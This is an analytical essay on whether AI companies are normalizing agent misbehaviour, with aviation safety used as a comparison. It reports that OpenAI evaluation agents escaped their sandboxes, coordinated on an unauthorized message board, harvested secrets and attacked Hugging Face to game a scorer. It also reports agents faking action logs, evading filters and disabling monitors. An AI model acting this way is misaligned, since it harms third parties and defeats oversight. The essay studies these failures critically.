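On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity involving the package store. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the security tool. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. The two companies then realized they were investigating the same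 intruder.

Before the attack, OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts, for signs of misbehaviour. It ran these monitors on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI later found that the version in use by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The July version might not have done as well, since OpenAI improved its monitors after the attack and knew by then what to look for.

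A day's notice would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The people who received the alert of 27 June traced it to the right evaluation but let the run continue. Staff had given OpenAI far more warning than the software would have, 46 days from the observation in late May and 14 days from the June alert. More monitoring would have made the agents' behaviour harder to miss, but OpenAI also needed a rule for what to do once someone noticed it.

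### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research to study how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

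Many of these agents had tasks that no one could solve in the intended way. They soon worked out how to generate the right answers, but thought an automated scorer would reject answers they had not reached in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. Agents often recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought doing so would help the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

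Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They could not query the main model. The transcripts, about 1,300 in all, were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was misleading. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small tests in which agents had faked the record of their actions.

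These limits affect what is known about the human decisions more than what is known about the number of agents involved. The agreed scope excluded the earlier events in training, OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation, so the outside investigators could not say why nothing came of the May observation or why staff let the June run continue. OpenAI's technical report gives no explanation either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially no reasoning by OpenAI employees. Investigators of NASA, by contrast, had memos, flight reviews and sworn testimony.

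### How far OpenAI accepted the deviation

OpenAI's staff took the first step in normalization of deviance, which is noticing a departure from one's own standard. They had built the sandboxes to keep agents apart and control their internet access, and by the end of May a team had watched agents get past both limits.

It is less clear that anyone judged this acceptable. The team in May may have thought the behaviour was harmless, reported it to someone who did nothing, or meant to come back to it later. An organization can ignore an anomaly without deciding whether it is acceptable, and then there is no judgment for people to rely on later.

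The advice of 27 June comes closest to acceptance, because the staff knew what the agents were doing and let them continue. They may have thought the agents were doing their job, since a hacking test would be expected to produce suspicious network activity. If so, they made much the same mistake as NASA when it called foam damage "in-family". The activity was of a familiar kind, but nobody had asked the agents to hack OpenAI's own package store or to talk to one another.

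Stopping the run may also have been difficult. OpenAI has since begun building tools to halt evaluations quickly, which suggests that responders lacked good ones in June. It would also help to know how many similar alerts the staff handled that month, because dismissing one alert is normal triage in a week with hundreds of false alarms but much harder to defend if it was the only one.

The burden of proof seems to have been on anyone who wanted to stop the run. Staff had found agents using a channel they were not supposed to have, and the run continued even though, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, nobody had shown that continuing was safe. After the attack, OpenAI shifted the burden for its most severe alerts to anyone who wanted to continue.

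There is little evidence that the June decision became a new standard. Thiokol wrote down how much O-ring erosion to allow, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have done the same for unauthorized communication. Staff took the package store offline on 5 July, the same day they discovered that agents controlled it, even though they knew of no harm to anyone outside the company.

The restart on 7 July was less cautious. OpenAI had closed the holes it knew about, but it ran the same kind of test on the same persistent model, still without monitoring the agents' reasoning. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so many agents again had a strong reason to look for another way to pass them. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

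OpenAI may have become used to dealing with escapes this way. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an anonymous employee who told TIME, "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to ..." If that describes the usual practice, OpenAI had come to accept that escapes would happen and that patching the hole was enough to carry on, even if it didn't consider them harmless. NASA did something similar in 1983, when it closed the report on a large foam loss by noting that it had repaired the tiles.

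Patching works well against a software flaw but much less well against agents that keep looking for flaws. OpenAI later found that one of the training runs behind the main model had made agents more likely to probe their surroundings. But this was one person's remark, and OpenAI measured the trend only after the attack, so the staff who approved the restart may not have known that the agents were getting worse.

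### Warnings that did not reach the right people

The leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand how important the communication between agents was. A team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it eight days before the leaders' investigation began. The shuttle program manager had likewise not known about the launch constraint on the O-rings.

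This is a clear case of structural secrecy, since nothing suggests that anyone hid the board. OpenAI says that agents' misbehaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take people from several specialist teams. A security engineer who finds an intruder wants to know how it got in, and in July OpenAI answered that question well. But it apparently did not ask why agents that were supposed to work alone had started helping one another, which an alignment researcher would also have wanted to know.

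Better communication might have changed the outcome. If leaders had known that agents had been sharing methods for weeks, they would have had good reason to doubt that one repair was enough, and they might have kept the evaluations closed until they could watch them. Stopping the June run would not have prevented the attack by itself, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from runs that began after the restart.

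The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives did receive a different warning, e-mailed by two employees months before the attack. Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reproduces the article's opening, which says the two were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The company told the newspaper that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

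Production pressure can explain that answer, but structural secrecy cannot, because the executives had the information. If the newspaper's account is right, the answer was the clearest decision anyone at OpenAI made about the risk, and it concerned the same kind of gap that OpenAI later listed among the causes of the attack.

This was still not normalization of deviance in the strict sense. The employees were describing a missing safeguard, and the executives who turned them down had not necessarily seen any agent misbehave, whereas NASA's managers had seen a series of damaged parts. The executives chose a faster schedule over better monitoring of the tests, which made later anomalies easier to miss.

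### What took OpenAI by surprise

Much of what the agents did in July was new. They used previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of automated agents mounting an unauthorized offensive. On 17 July, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data, which is good evidence that the people who sent the message did not suspect their own agents. If they had come to tolerate such attacks, they would have recognized this one sooner.

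But OpenAI could tell that its sandbox was failing without foreseeing an attack on another company. By 6 July, various staff had seen agents communicate, reach the internet and take over an internal service. Feynman's objection to the O-ring "safety factor" applies here too, because the sandbox's designers had expected none of this and could not assume that the next escape would be no worse.

The three warnings stand out more in hindsight than they would have at the time. Staff at a large AI company see many odd results and security alerts, and most lead to nothing. Jackson and Ford (2026) say in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed multiple chances to spot the activity. This is true of the company as a whole, but perhaps not of any one person in it. Someone who saw a single agent leave a note in May had much less reason for alarm than a reader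 who knows how many agents joined in.

OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter account says they "should have". "Should have" better fits the evidence of 27 June and 5 July. It was reasonable not to expect a disaster in late May, but an organization that had forbidden internet access should have had someone find out how an agent got it.

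### Whether two months is long enough

One could object that two months is too short for normalization. NASA relaxed its standard for O-ring damage over more than four years and two dozen flights, with formal reviews along the way. OpenAI's agents left their first request for help on 12 May and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. A company can hardly come to treat an exception as normal in that time, especially if different people see each warning and never discuss them with each other.

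AI development moves faster, but counting decisions instead of months does not help much here, because the public record contains only three: nobody acted on the observation in May, staff let a run continue in June, and OpenAI restarted the tests in July. A company may train several models in the time NASA took to prepare one flight, and thousands of agents can run in an afternoon, but a run that nobody reviews cannot reassure anyone.

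The better reply is that the history began before May. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. According to other Reuters reporting relayed by The Decoder, an agent once left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get around internal restrictions, and models switched off monitoring systems in earlier tests. If OpenAI had dealt with such episodes for years by patching the problem and carrying on, the two months were only the last part of the process.

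This earlier history is only weak evidence of normalization. A company can have poor security practices without tolerating agents that escape, and employees who keep complaining have plainly not accepted the problem. METR adds that several OpenAI researchers described a general tendency among these models to create unauthorized message boards since at least May, but it does not report when the researchers learned this. Their account would be strong evidence of normalization if they knew in May and thought of it as a quirk, but no evidence if they found out in August by reading old transcripts.

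On the evidence so far, structural secrecy and production pressure explain more of what happened at OpenAI than normalization does. The June advice and the July restart look like early steps towards normalization, but the agents attacked before anyone could see whether more would follow. Internal records could change this assessment. The on-call notes from 27 June would show whether staff cited earlier harmless escapes as a reason to continue, and the records of older escapes would show whether OpenAI had once treated them more seriously. Some of the people who might know have left, including two researchers who had worked on OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI fired them in the autumn, citing violations of its information-handling rules (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

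### Similar intrusions elsewhere

Other AI companies had similar problems. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found intrusions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, both Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

Anthropic's failure was different in kind from OpenAI's June decision. Anthropic found the intrusions by searching old records, which suggests that its staff had not noticed them at the time and so could not have approved them. The main remedy is to look for intrusions sooner. A company with no known escapes may therefore just not have checked. OpenAI's staff also deserve some credit for noticing their agents' behaviour in May, even though the company then did too little about it.

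The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 agent actions outside the scope of its cyber tests. METR cites the institute's report on unsanctioned behaviour as evidence that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards. If agents from several developers do this, the behaviour probably comes more from how companies now train agents than from anything specific to OpenAI.

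The institute counted actions that fell outside a written scope, a baseline that stays the same when a new model arrives. But calculating a rate from the 19 actions would require the number of test runs. The count also can't be compared with the 700 agents at OpenAI, because a single agent can take many out-of-scope actions, and some may be as minor as looking at a file it did not need.

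## Whether users, companies and the public are growing more tolerant

Only a few specialists saw OpenAI's agents misbehave before July 2026. If tolerance of AI misbehaviour is growing more widely, it should also show in how people use agents, in companies' own safety policies, and in how the public reacts to incidents.

### Users who stop approving each step

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on Embrace The Red, that the AI industry risked repeating the failures behind the *Challenger* disaster. The essay's premise is that language models are unreliable. They do not always follow instructions, and an attacker can misdirect them through prompt injection, by hiding commands in something they read, such as a web page or an e-mail. A cautious designer would therefore check a model's output before it could do damage.

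Companies increasingly let agents act on that output anyway, and usually nothing goes wrong. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's claim that people then skip human oversight because "it worked last time", and so mistake a lack of successful attacks for good security. Willison also worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused an economic loss that made headlines. The 2026 incidents made headlines, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, not following an attacker's hidden commands.

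Rehberger uses "normalization of deviance" to mean a gradual over-reliance on model output. This is looser than Vaughan's definition and presupposes that people trust agents more than they should. Whether they do depends on how well they check the agents' work and how often the agents go wrong.

Anthropic has published data on how people check Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, and users approve 93% of these requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Users can also turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the use of full auto-approval rises with experience, from about 20% of the time among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among people with 750 sessions.

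But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Blockchain News reports that new users did so in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this, in the text copied in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, as people no longer reviewing every action and stepping in only when needed. This could be a better use of attention, because someone who has just approved fifty harmless file edits probably won't read the next request closely and might catch more by watching the work as a whole.

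The interruption figures are weak evidence for this, however. A user who approves each step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Suppose everyone, new or experienced, interrupts 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% when using auto-approval. If 20% of turns are auto-approved, the overall rate is 5% (0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1%). If 40% are, it is 9%. The move to auto-approval could therefore explain the whole increase without anyone becoming more attentive.

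The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They may have been comfortable with auto-approval from the start. Anthropic also cautions that, because manual approval is the default, part of the change may just be people setting up the product to suit their preferences (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026).

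People also let the agent work for longer. Between late September and early January, the longest turns (those at the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, according to the summary on jc-aiwiki. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic suggested that users' trust was growing steadily. It also concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle.

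That conclusion is about ability, so it does not contradict Rehberger. Anthropic mentions METR's estimate that a model could complete tasks that would take a person about five hours. An agent that capable may still leak a password if it reads a malicious web page. A user's 750 uneventful sessions are also little evidence of safety against prompt injection if no attacker targeted any of them.

Some developers are also letting machines do the checking. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that lets a separate reviewer agent give final approval for risky steps. Osmani also sees developers relying more on evidence an agent produces, such as passing tests and screenshots. A reviewer agent does not get bored, so it might do better than a person who approves almost everything. But the tests and screenshots are useful only if the agent cannot tamper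 with them.

Users clearly review fewer individual steps than they used to, but the data don't show whether they now miss more problems. Anthropic could find out by adding harmless decoys, such as an attempt to open a fake password file, to the sessions of users who had agreed to take part. If experienced users caught fewer decoys than new ones, they would have become less vigilant. If they caught as many while approving fewer steps, they would be directing their attention more effectively.

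### What companies changed in their safety policies

AI companies' safety policies are easier to track than users' attention, because the companies publish each version. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both name dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards a model with those abilities needs. In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

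A year later Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to that policy, and its policy page lists four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). Staff finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, used different tests from those specified, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area did not design the tests to establish a required safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It began to track the missing techniques but dealt with the other three shortfalls by changing or clarifying the policy, for example by extending the deadline to six months.

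This has the form of normalization of deviance, but Anthropic had a sensible reason, since rushing the tests made them worse, and it reported the shortfalls itself. The three-day delay was also a minor lapse. The same revision added a new threshold for AI that can speed up AI research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lets the company adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

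The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But the clause also moves the baseline for judging added risk. If a rival weakened its safeguards several times, OpenAI could weaken its own each time, stay slightly stricter than the rival, and truthfully report that no single adjustment had added much risk to a world the rival had already made more dangerous. A limit on the total change from the 2025 requirements would prevent this, but the clause has none. OpenAI has to announce each adjustment, so outsiders could at least add them up.

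OpenAI said it revised the framework as a whole because its models would soon be able to cause severe harm without safeguards, it was releasing them more often, more companies were building advanced AI, and it had learned from experience. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the changes as stronger requirements and clearer guidance. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critical website AI Lab Watch judged the new version, which covers the danger from misaligned models used inside the company, clearly better, notably for that reason, but objected that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

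Anthropic made a narrower change in May 2025, when it relaxed a security requirement just as it had to start meeting it. That month it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to a model, and it decided that the security part of these safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee stealing the model. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the main danger was many people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats a model's safeguards than through theft.

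### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole scaling policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic declines to commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that the risk is contained and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

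Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that the old thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Two weeks earlier, the company had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had passed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic also cited slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements on its own. It said it could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

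Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had forced the company to fall behind. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

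The rewrite also shifted part of the burden of proof. The old policy required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards before it could continue. Under the new one, its promises to delay apply only when it has good evidence about its competitors, which it admits it will often lack. When the evidence is thin, the default is now to go ahead, as it was on the night before *Challenger*'s launch. Anthropic must still publish reports explaining why the benefits of its models justify the risks.

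Opinions differ on whether Anthropic broke its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, someone who takes significant responsibility for the change points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The writer accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was to blame. One commenter replied that the old policy had clearly read as unconditional and that Anthropic's employees had never described it otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

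Parts of the rewrite made the policy stricter. Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and to set public safety goals. It also promised to try not to lower a goal simply because it could not meet it, which is a direct precaution against normalization. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board consults about changes to the policy, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

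### OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's next rewrite followed bad news about its own models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had "Critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its framework. It slowed Astra's development, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework therefore did restrain OpenAI, despite heavy competitive pressure.

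Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the framework would change. OpenAI attributed the urgency to the Hugging Face attack, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its research. It had already begun requiring stronger isolation for risky work and monitoring all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

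Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed the new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. Still, the company could perhaps have taken some of them earlier. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had not monitored the escaped model because it underestimated what the model could do.

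In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to publish an update before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it announced the rewrite only after Astra appeared to have reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's Critical designation on 1 September.

The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra but let some training and testing continue under stricter security requirements. It could argue that those requirements were the standard, or that the rule did not yet apply to a model that only might be Critical. But its August announcement did not describe the requirements as a Critical standard, so an outsider could not easily tell whether OpenAI had followed the rule or interpreted it to suit itself.

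*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which did this work. OpenAI disputes this.

| Date and company | Main change | What came before | Company's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Test deadline extended from three months to six; AI research threshold added | Tests finished three days late | Rushed tests were worse |
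| March 2025, Anthropic | Threshold added for help with state weapons programmes; promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | No event named | Dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Safeguards adjustable if a rival releases a risky model | More frequent releases and more rivals | A rival's release would limit what safeguards achieve |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Sophisticated insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | ASL-3 about to take effect | Theft was not the main danger |
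| February 2026, Anthropic | Promise to pause made conditional on competitors; public risk reports added | Tests could no longer clearly rule out a threshold | Unclear tests, little regulation, safeguards too hard to build alone |
| April 2026, Anthropic | Trust given powers over outside review | The February rewrite | None given in its summary |
| August 2026, OpenAI | Rewrite announced; monitoring and isolation extended | Hugging Face attack; evidence about Astra | Safeguards must stay ahead of models' abilities |

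Several of these revisions loosened one rule and tightened another, and the most recent ones in the table added safeguards, so the rules have not steadily loosened. The clearest pattern is that both companies, ten months apart, made some of their commitments depend on what competitors do. This is good evidence that competition shapes the rules, but weaker evidence of normalization, because neither company justified the change by citing a record of harmless misbehaviour.

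Seven revisions at two companies are too few to support a general claim, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have behaved differently. The total also depends on what counts as a revision. Anthropic (2026) lists three other updates between April and July 2026 that the table leaves out. The only reasons available are those the companies chose to publish.

### From single incidents to tens of thousands

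Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how public reports of misbehaving agents grew from isolated stories in the spring to what he calls a flood in September. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic disclosed incidents over the summer, and OpenAI revealed dozens more in late September. Its agents had sent internal data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had also contacted a United Nations data site more than 16,000 times between April and June and had gotten around a filter meant to block them.

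In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 26 September, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. The figure came from unnamed sources, who expected it to grow. It included both successful and failed attempts, as well as tests in which companies deliberately tried to make models misbehave. Most episodes were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

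The jump from a few known incidents to tens of thousands partly reflects how much companies test and how hard they have started to look. Mills notes that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not pass any other way, so a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

There are some signs that people are getting used to AI agents misbehaving. Mills writes that such misbehaviour "is becoming synonymous with frontier AI development", and Parekh puts it in a collection of "Forever Problems". People who expect a problem to last forever may stop seeing each new case as a reason to act. They can also come to judge other incidents against the most severe one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face attack the worst incident the company had seen. That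 may be true, but the comparison makes the leak of users' images look minor. Some people at OpenAI regard the attack as a one-off.

### Calls to slow down

Signs of alarm are at least as strong as signs of tolerance. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that members of the US Congress stepped up their efforts to introduce the AI Kill Switch bill after the first disclosures. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the September figures prompted new demands for government action.

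AI companies also began to call for slower development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that all the leading developers signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. It calls "pacing" an anodyne term and points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should mean giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length of delay. Such a letter is easy to sign, so the companies' later decisions are better evidence of what they were willing to tolerate.

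Anthropic's position changed considerably in the autumn. In mid-August it maintained that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. In November its chief executive published a second essay calling for restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

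Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training, while Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to the release and quotes Amodei as saying it could last longer if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Either way, Anthropic was more cautious than its policy required, which is the opposite of what we would expect if tolerance were growing.

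Outside pressure may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to pause. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Its shares rose on the news, so investors did not obviously punish it for slowing down, though share prices can move for many reasons.

Most of these signs come from executives, politicians and campaigners, whose reactions may differ from the wider public's. Opinion polls can measure the public's views, but a single poll can't show whether people have become more or less worried. That requires asking similar samples the same question before and after the incidents. The subject of the question also matters, because someone can grow more afraid of AI in general while caring less about each new escape.

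Attention per incident is a more direct measure of habituation, but it can fall even while total attention rises. If known incidents rose from 10 to 20,000 and news coverage grew a hundredfold, coverage per incident would fall by 95%. A fairer test would compare incidents of similar severity at different dates, such as by counting the articles, searches or questions in parliament that followed each of two break-ins at outside companies a year apart.

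Such comparisons need consistent records. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the industry has no standard way to report agents' security failures, and that a coalition of more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia and Cisco, has proposed one. Participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records of them. Even with such records, a drop in attention would not prove that people had come to accept the behaviour. Similarly, fewer tweets about unusual weather did not mean that it had stopped bothering people.

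## What makes hazardous industries act on small anomalies

Aviation has kept shared records of near misses since the 1970s, after a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington. The pilots told their company, but it had no way to pass the information to other airlines (NASA, 2021). Six weeks later the same misunderstanding led TWA Flight 514 into the same mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

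The US government set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. Protected reporting is one of six conditions that seem to help organizations correct small anomalies instead of absorbing them:

1. The organization writes down its limits before operation starts.
2. Crossing a limit halts the operation by default.
3. Someone outside the production chain has the authority to halt it.
4. People can report problems, including their own mistakes, without being punished.
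5. Independent investigators publish what they find.
6. Someone tracks the total change from a fixed baseline, not just the latest step.

The evidence for these conditions comes mostly from accidents, where investigators look for what was missing, and from a few organizations with good safety records. Nobody has measured how much each condition reduces risk.

### Confidential reports from pilots

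The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) helps fund it, but NASA runs it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognized that people would be reluctant to confess to the agency that enforces the rules.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, pilots get immunity from fines and suspension in return for reporting an accidental violation within ten days, although the FAA can still find that a violation took place. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter with questions before removing all identifying details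 and destroying the original. NASA says no reporter's identity has ever been breached.

By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. Monthly intake grew from about 400 reports in the early days to 8,841 in 2023. About 7% of reports end up in the public database, according to AOPA.

These numbers measure activity, and the evidence that the system improves safety is mostly anecdotal. ASRS cannot order repairs itself, but after one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misread in bad weather. After another, the FAA arranged to correct a chart that disagreed with the one its controllers used. Nobody knows whether either of these small anomalies would have caused an accident. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, because it depends on how much people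 fly and how much they trust the system. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

Immunity removes only one of the reasons people don't report problems. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital where staff didn't report recurring problems because the online reporting system was so slow and awkward. At a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents.

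### Investigators who do not regulate

When a US airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and publishes the probable cause. The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, but Congress made it fully separate in 1974. NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* explains that the department's own rules and operations affect safety, so an investigator inside it might have to criticize its own employer.

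The NTSB recommends changes but cannot impose them. By August 2024, recipients had carried out 82% of the more than 12,700 recommendations it had closed. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that the agency issued 131 recommendations in 2025, and closed 67 after acceptable action and nine after unacceptable action.

Some of these changes are easy to trace. In 2022 a seaplane crashed off Washington state, killing all ten people aboard. A lock ring was missing, which had let part of the tail controls unscrew in flight. The manufacturer now tells mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they disassemble that part. The NTSB closed its recommendation in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash.

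The best evidence that the NTSB had a larger effect is that US airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. Better aircraft, training and warning equipment also contributed, so it is unclear how much the NTSB contributed.

That run ended on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington's Reagan National Airport and killed all 67 people on the two aircraft. The danger was already known. After an earlier near miss there, in which an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter, a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The FAA did neither. *Flying* magazine reports more than 15,000 near misses between airliners and helicopters at the airport from October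 2021 to December 2024, including 85 at extremely close range. The NTSB's statement of probable cause included the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations.

Aviation therefore had the data and the warnings, but nothing forced the FAA to respond to them. A threshold set in advance, such as the number of very close encounters that would shut the route, might have forced it to respond.

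The control tower had no written limit either. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress that the controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" when handling ten aircraft shortly before the accident, and the number later rose to 12. The controller would have asked for a colleague to take over the helicopters if two more aircraft had arrived. Staff were available, but the tower's procedures did not say when to ask. Controllers also often relied on pilots to see and avoid each other. Homendy explained that this had worked so often that a controller would find it harder to notice when it was failing.

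### Peer review in nuclear power

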